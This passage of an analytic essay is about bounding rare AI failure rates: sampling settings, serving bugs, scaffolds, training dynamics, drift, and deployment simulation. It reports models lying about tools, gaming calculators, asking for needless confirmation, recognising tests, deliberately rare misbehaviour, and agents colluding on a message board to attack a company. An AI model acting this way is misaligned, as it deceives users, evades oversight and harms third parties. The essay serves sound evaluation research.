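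Now the operator raises the temperature to 1.3. If the software applies the temperature first, the probabilities become about 81%, 10%, 6% and 3%. The first two no longer add up to 95%, so top-p also keeps the third, and the failure occurs 6.1% of the time. If the software truncates first, the failure remains impossible. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates first by default. Two operators could therefore report the same model, temperature and threshold but have failure rates of 6.1% and zero at this step. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points in La Rosa's main tests at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, but average accuracy can change little even when the probability of one rare token changes a lot.

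Truncation can also make failures more likely, because it shifts probability from the tokens it discards to those it keeps. Suppose an agent has begun deleting the wrong files, and at each of the next 50 steps it has a 4% chance of stopping to check. Under plain sampling, it has an 87% chance of stopping at least once. A top-p threshold of 0.95 keeps only the 96% option of continuing, so the agent never stops.

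*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines a text generator as a model plus its truncation rule, and treats the tokens that rule discards as unreachable for that pair. A failure rate likewise describes the whole configuration.

### The software around the model

The configuration behind a model's name can change even if the operator changes nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third could remove the most probable token from consideration.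 Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting.

The bugs reduced answer quality, but the postmortem gives no figures for misbehaviour. Suppose a model fails once in a million requests on the right servers and once in a thousand on the wrong ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would make the overall failure rate nine times as high, and misrouting 16% would make it about 160 times as high.

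An agent's scaffold, the software that organises its calls to the model, can also affect its safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions that test for sycophancy, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

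Part of this may be a measurement effect. The third scaffold dropped the answer options from most of the partial tasks, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could alone move scores by about 5 to 20 points. Still, the opposite results for the two models mean a tester can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and assume it will be the same on another.

System prompts, tools and memory can have larger effects. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the worst system prompts often made a misaligned choice almost certain. A new tool can raise a failure rate from exactly zero, since an agent without email can't email private data to the wrong address. An agent with stored memory changes its own configuration as it works. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that such agents can drift without changes to their weights, because what they write to shared memory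 influences what they do later. A failure rate measured with empty memory may therefore not apply to an agent that has accumulated notes for months.

### Why training is not a ball between two valleys

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training, estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short way downhill. The random choice of batch adds noise, which can carry the weights over a ridge. Kramers' formula covers a similar situation, but it applies to a ball that receives pushes of constant strength and moves continuously, as in the earlier example. In training, the strength of the noise varies and the weights move in separate steps.

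The noise in stochastic gradient descent depends on the weights. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) derives that, near a minimum, the covariance of the noise is a quadratic function of the weights. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) uses several approximations to show that the strength of the noise is proportional to the loss. The barrier is then the difference in the logarithm of the loss, which depends on the ratio of the losses. Kramers' formula uses the difference in loss, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is as high a barrier as a rise from 1.00 to 1.01, but on the logarithmic scale the first is about 70 times as high.

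The noise also depends on direction. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the approximation, which they call somewhat crude, that its covariance is proportional to the curvature of the loss. The noise is then strong in steep directions and weak in flat ones. They also show that the size of the steps matters. For a single weight with constant noise, in a valley of curvature c with learning rate η (which sets the step size), the variance of the weight is

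2/(2 − ηc)

times what a theory of continuous movement predicts. The factor is 2 when ηc is 1 and 10 when ηc is 1.8. A weight that fluctuates more also escapes more often, so the continuous theory underestimates the escape rate from sharp valleys.

Researchers have also proposed that training noise includes occasional very large jumps, which could carry the weights over a ridge in a single step. The width of a valley might then matter more than its depth. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* leaves such jumps to future work. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* explains the heavy-tailed distribution of trained weights without assuming noise of infinite variance, so the heavy tails alone don't prove the jumps exist.

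### A barrier that seemed fifty times too low

The earlier example of a calculated barrier fifty times too low comes from *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, a June 2026 study. The study trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and deliberately trapped it in a state in which it had learned one of two features. It then measured how long the noise took to free the network, repeating the test 50 times at each of five learning rates.

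In Kramers' formula, the logarithm of the waiting time rises linearly with the barrier divided by the temperature. Here the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The measurements fitted a straight line (R² = 0.991) whose slope gave a barrier of 0.15 (± 0.05), while the calculation gave about 0.003.

The paper attributes the gap to the other 169 directions in which the weights can move, whose curvatures at the valley floor and at the pass add a term to the effective barrier. This explanation doesn't fit the paper's formula. The added term is proportional to the temperature, so dividing by the temperature turns it into a constant, which shifts the whole line without changing the slope that the 0.15 comes from. The sign also appears to be wrong. The paper supposes that the pass is broader than the valley, which in the standard formula makes escape faster,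 not slower.

The discrepancy may be smaller than reported. Putting the study's stated values into its formula for the barrier gives between 0.02 and 0.03, not 0.003, which would reduce the discrepancy from a factor of 50 to a factor of between 5 and 7. An error in converting the learning rate to a temperature could account for the rest. The experiment is good evidence that waiting times in this small network depend exponentially on the noise, but not that anyone can predict them from the loss surface. The network also improved when it escaped, because it learned its second feature.

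### When the valley floor is flat

Kramers' formula also assumes that the lowest point of each valley is isolated. In large networks, many different weights can give the same lowest loss, and the floor may be a connected set with corners and crossings. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, published in November, derive the average time to leave such a degenerate well. At low temperature ε, it is approximately

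C × ε^(λ − d/2) × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1) × exp(h/ε)

Here h is the height of the barrier, d is the number of weights and C is a constant. λ and m describe the shape of the floor. As s approaches 0, the volume of weights with loss below s shrinks in proportion to s^λ × (log(1/s))^(m − 1). For an ordinary bowl, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so both extra factors disappear and Kramers' law remains.

A flatter floor has a smaller λ, so at low enough temperatures the weights stay longer even if the barrier is no higher. In Wang and Zhu's two-dimensional example, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Ignoring a constant factor, the extra factor is about 46 at a temperature of 0.01 and about 920 at 0.0001.

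The formula is a theorem about an idealised system with constant noise that is equal in all directions, exactly two separate sets of optimal weights, and a single ordinary pass between them. Wang and Zhu say that applying it to real training would require handling noise that varies with position and showing that the continuous approximation remains accurate over long waits. The formula also gives only an average time. Calculating the probability of leaving within a given training period requires the whole distribution of waiting times.

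The theorem also doesn't establish that different wells correspond to different behaviours. Two distant sets of weights can represent the same model, so researchers would have to compare the models' predictions or internal representations. Wang and Zhu also note that the weights can move along a connected floor without crossing any barrier. If behaviour differs along the floor, a model could change from safe to unsafe while its loss stays at the minimum, and the formula would not predict the change.

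### Does an aligned system drift?

A model might also become unsafe gradually. It could start out doing what its developers intend and become misaligned through a long series of modifications, each of which looks harmless by itself.

In the simplest version, each modification shifts the system's behaviour by a random amount with standard deviation 1, and the system becomes unacceptable when the total shift in the harmful direction reaches 10. This assumes that the shifts are independent and that nothing tends to reverse them. After 100 modifications, the total shift has a standard deviation of 10, and the system has about a 30% chance of having crossed the limit at some point. If the shifts also tend slightly in the harmful direction on average, the effect of that tendency grows in proportion to the number of modifications and eventually exceeds the random variation.

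The hypothesis fails if developers correct the drift strongly enough. If they remove 10% of the accumulated shift at every modification, its standard deviation levels off at about 2.3, and the chance of crossing the limit within 100 modifications falls below one in a thousand. But drift may continue in aspects of the system's behaviour that developers can't measure and so can't correct.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that Lam and colleagues modelled alignment drift in agents that learn from experience as a diffusion process. Without active regularisation, which holds behaviour near its starting point, the agents' behaviour diverged at a rate proportional to the variance of their experiences. In simulations, the divergence was substantial after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate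 because real experiences may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

*SAHOO* (2026) proposes a safeguard for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. The safeguard uses calibration data to set how much drift to allow and adds a training penalty intended to preserve safety properties through each cycle. Its formal bounds on the risk of regression depend on how well the drift measure captures the failures that matter.

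### Three million clean runs, then an update

Three million runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about one in a million on the tested version's failure rate, but no bound on the next version's rate. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the tested version's failure rate. This probability does not depend on the next version's rate, so the result is equally compatible with any value of that rate, including 100%.

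To carry the bound over, the tester must assume some link between the two rates. A simple assumption is that the new rate is at most c times the old one, p₂ ≤ c × p₁. If c is 10, the upper bound becomes one in 100,000.

The tester can also combine old and new runs. If the new version completes m runs without a failure, the chance that both records are clean is at most about exp(−p₂(n/c + m)). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

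3/(m + n/c)

Each old run therefore counts as 1/c of a new one. The table applies this to three million clean runs on the old version.

| Assumed limit on the new rate | Bound with no new runs | Bound after 10,000 clean new runs |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the old rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At most 2 times worse | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| At most 10 times worse | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 103,000 |
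| At most 100 times worse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,400 |
| No limit | None | 1 in 3,300 |

The limit compounds with each update. If every version can be up to ten times worse than the one before, a bound of one in a million rises, without new tests, to one in a thousand after three updates and to 100% after six. If each version gets 10,000 clean runs and can be at most twice as bad as the last, the runs on all earlier versions together count as at most another 10,000 clean runs on the current one.

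The limit also has to be very reliable. If one update in a thousand breaks it and produces a model that fails 1% of the time, those updates add one in 100,000 to the average failure rate, which equals the entire bound in the example with c = 10.

### What could justify "at most ten times worse"?

For a few changes, such as switching from plain sampling to top-p at the same temperature, the most the failure rate can rise can be calculated. With a threshold of 0.999, the kept tokens have a total probability of at least 0.999, so rescaling raises each one by a factor of at most 1/0.999. No answer of up to 200 tokens can become more than 1.22 times as probable, so the rate of failing answers can't rise by more than that factor. With a threshold of 0.99, the limit for 200 tokens is a factor of about 7.5. For an agent that writes 5,000 tokens, it is about 150 even at 0.999. Switching from top-p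 to plain sampling has no such limit, because plain sampling can bring back failures that top-p had made impossible.

New weights come with no such guarantee. A developer can compare the token probabilities of the old and new versions on many texts, but this measures the difference only on those texts. The largest increase in a token's probability may occur in a situation that none of them includes.

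Past updates provide weaker evidence. If none of 59 comparable updates raised the failure rate more than tenfold, the formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of updates that do. This bound applies to the next update only if it is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Developers will also usually have had to measure the effects of earlier updates on common failures, which may respond differently from rare ones.

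Tests that find two configurations equivalent can also be less reassuring than they seem. Gringras set a margin of two percentage points in advance, and two of the scaffolds stayed within it on average. That margin is strict for a failure rate of 10%, but a rate of one in a million could become 20,000 times as high and stay within it.

Broadwater suggests repeating the same sampling tests at every version update, which would reveal large changes in common failures. To check that a failure rate of one in a million has not risen more than tenfold, a tester needs about 300,000 runs of the new version without a failure. If the tester instead assumes that the rate has not risen more than tenfold, the three million old runs provide as much evidence as those 300,000 new ones.

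## Do rates estimated before release match those seen afterwards?

A developer can check an assumption like "at most ten times worse" by forecasting a new model's failure rates before release and counting failures afterwards. This works for failures common enough to count in real use. OpenAI has tried it on several versions of the model behind ChatGPT. Most of its forecasts were close, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming the old rates would continue.

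### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start from recent conversations with the current model. They pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to that point. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for each type of failure. The share of failing replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model.

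The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the new model never continues from its own mistakes. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would react. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million real conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about failures in those settings. They tracked 20 categories, including 11 kinds of harmful content and several kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

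The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

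The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The table shows some of these rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
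|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were too low, which is a more dangerous error than being too high when deciding whether to release a model.

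Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict which failures would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the harmful-content categories. In the 13 cases where the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times (92%) and the Challenging Prompts tests did so 7 times (54%).

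Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the prediction each time was no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better predictor, but the evidence is weaker than the two percentages suggest.

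### Was it better than assuming no change?

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast that took much less work, which assumed GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. They scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

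To see whether chance could explain the average, they reversed the sign of the score difference in every possible combination of categories. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

This scoring rule gives most weight to common failures. It penalises an error by a given factor about 100 times as heavily at 100 failures per 100,000 replies as at 1 per 100,000. Fabricated facts, the first row of the table, affected the result more than any other category, and without that category the average would have favoured the simulation. An earlier version of the analysis had a p-value of 0.20, but it used a mistyped rate for fabricated facts in GPT-5.2 (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7), which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

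Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates had changed substantially. It came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because it selects the categories where the old rates turned out to be wrong, and nobody knows before release which those will be. But developers who assume no change get no warning of increases such as the tripling in lying about tools, which the simulation correctly predicted.

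### Twenty-one times too low

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. In 700,000 replies, those rates give about 12 and 246 cases, a gap too large to be chance. The simulation had also predicted a large decrease from GPT-5.2, but the rate tripled.

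To find the cause, the researchers ran the simulation again after the release, this time with the beginnings of GPT-5.4's own conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast / observed = (forecast / rate from new conversations) × (rate from new conversations / observed)

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulated environment on old and new conversations. It measures the combined effect of changes in what users ask and of having the old model's replies in the history. In the second ratio, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. If the simulated environment halves the rate and the old conversations double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

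For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment alone must therefore have lowered the rate by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve real users. They say they have since fixed this.

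A developer can measure the second ratio before a release by simulating the model already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, where the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for harmful content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. The check can miss a problem that affects only the new model, for example if the new model relies on a tool that the old one rarely used.

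Comparing simulations of two models cancels any distortion that changes both models' rates by the same factor. OpenAI therefore simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast how the newer model would differ. The absolute rates are harder to trust. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy in about 56 of 100,000 replies, and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. In July, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from a revised simulation was 8.6 per 100,000, with no significant difference between the two models in that category. The estimate for roughly the same behaviour had dropped by a factor of about six, and changes in the simulation, the grading or the conversations could have caused the drop.

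The revision also prevented OpenAI from fairly comparing its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only one of these models whose forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome and later checked against it.

### The rate moves while the model stays the same

Failure rates also changed from week to week while a single model was deployed. For the median category, this variation was larger than the difference between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods.

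Some of the variation must be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 50,000 conversations a week, so a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would occur about five times a week on average, and could easily occur three times one week and seven the next. Even so, a forecast based on several months of conversations may describe a mix of requests that users no longer send. The researchers used long periods for broader coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

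They also tried conversations much further from current use, taken from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside tester without access to private conversations could therefore get a rough idea of the rates of common failures. For the deception categories, the graders usually read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When this reasoning was hidden, the average error was a factor of 3.1 rather than 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

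### What 700,000 conversations can't show

Forecasting a rate requires knowing what to count, so Williams and colleagues had an automated system read the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated the lowest rate at which this audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations should catch a new kind. They assumed that the system would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds, or 0.5% for each. A kind has to occur about 20 times on average for the chance of fewer than ten occurrences to be that low, which is a rate of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations.

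The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. But there is little evidence for the assumption that it detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs ten times. In a retrospective test, it found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, though this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

At a failure rate of one in a million, 700,000 conversations contain 0.7 failures on average and have a 50% chance of containing none. The audit would need about 20 million conversations to reach the same sensitivity. Bounding the rate of an already known failure at one in a million takes far fewer: three million replies in which it never appears. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

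The comparison with real use provides no direct evidence about rates as low as one in a million either. The rarest category in GPT-5.4's traffic occurred in 2.2 of 100,000 replies, which is 22 times that rate. An environment that makes a common tool failure eight times less frequent might reduce a rare one by more, or not at all.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, a form of importance sampling over inputs, but leave this to future work. Oversampling would not help with failures that only a new ability makes possible, because users of the old model may never have asked for anything that triggers them.

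### Simulating an agent's tools

Realistic conditions are harder to create for agents, which can change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For a test on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. The second model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

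They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. But the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might notice differences that it missed. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge simulated runs of that same model, the judge picked the simulated run as the real one 42% of the time.

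That simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that monitoring showed increases of similar size when employees began using the model. This is encouraging, but it confirms only a relative change inside one company and leaves the failure rate of agents in public use unconfirmed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for such behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card gives the same warning about applying internal results to outside users.

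Simulation can also be useful without predicting a rate. Developers at the bank Nubank run customer-service agents through batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes to catch faults before customers see them. *Screen Before You Serve*, a 2026 paper on this work, says the aim is to support development decisions, not to reproduce real use perfectly. Even a batch with no failures would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

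### When the model knows it is a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. To measure how often this might happen with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of the model to label each record as a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any discussion of how others would grade or monitor it.

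| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels the record as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

In simulated conversations, the copies labelled 5.1% as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The copies seem to have recognised traditional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in one, but monitors that read the reasoning judged more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations that thoughts about being tested had influenced the model's decisions.

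Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test and fails once in 1,000 replies when it doesn't. If it recognises a share r of the inputs, its measured failure rate is

r × 0 + (1 − r) × 0.001

If the model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it fails in 10 per million test replies and 950 per million real ones. A test with a million replies would find about ten failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of 17 per million. With 100 million replies, the upper bound would fall to about 10.5 per million. The larger test estimates the failure rate in tests more precisely, which moves the upper bound further below the real rate. Adding replies does not change the difference between the two rates.

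A tester who knew r could divide the measured rate by 1 − r, but small errors in r could change the result a lot. Taking r to be 99.5% instead of 99% would double it. The correction also assumes that the tests the model fails to recognise are otherwise like real use. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero however many replies the tester collects.

Simulated deployment reduces this bias by making the inputs look like real use. But the comparison with real conversations used GPT-5.2, and later models may be more likely to notice that they are being tested. According to the AI publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra said that it was being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research doubted how much its own tests of Astra could show. OpenAI lists such awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. Astra attacked none of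 a set of planted targets, but OpenAI notes that this did not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* reports that frontier models can also take an action at a chosen, very low rate when asked to. Finding no failures in testing therefore does not rule out deliberately rare misbehaviour.

### When agents fail together

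Even a correct average failure rate can mislead if agents influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

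Suppose agents work in groups of 1,200, and 700 agents join an attack in one group out of 1,000, while none do in the others. The average failure rate is 700 in 1.2 million, or about one in 1,700 per agent. If the agents failed independently at that rate, a group would contain 0.7 failures on average, and the chance of ten or more would be about four in a billion. The actual chance is one in 1,000. Assuming independence also greatly overstates the chance of at least one failure in a group, at 50% instead of 0.1%.

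A tester estimating how often groups fail should therefore count each group as one trial, so an upper bound of 1% requires 299 groups without a failure, not 299 agents. Testing agents in isolation can't replace these trials, because isolated agents can't influence each other.

OpenAI has begun to measure part of this risk with a simulated message board that contains improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. The test measures how one agent reacts to messages the testers wrote, but not how often a group of agents would start such a board on its own, or how many would join once others had.
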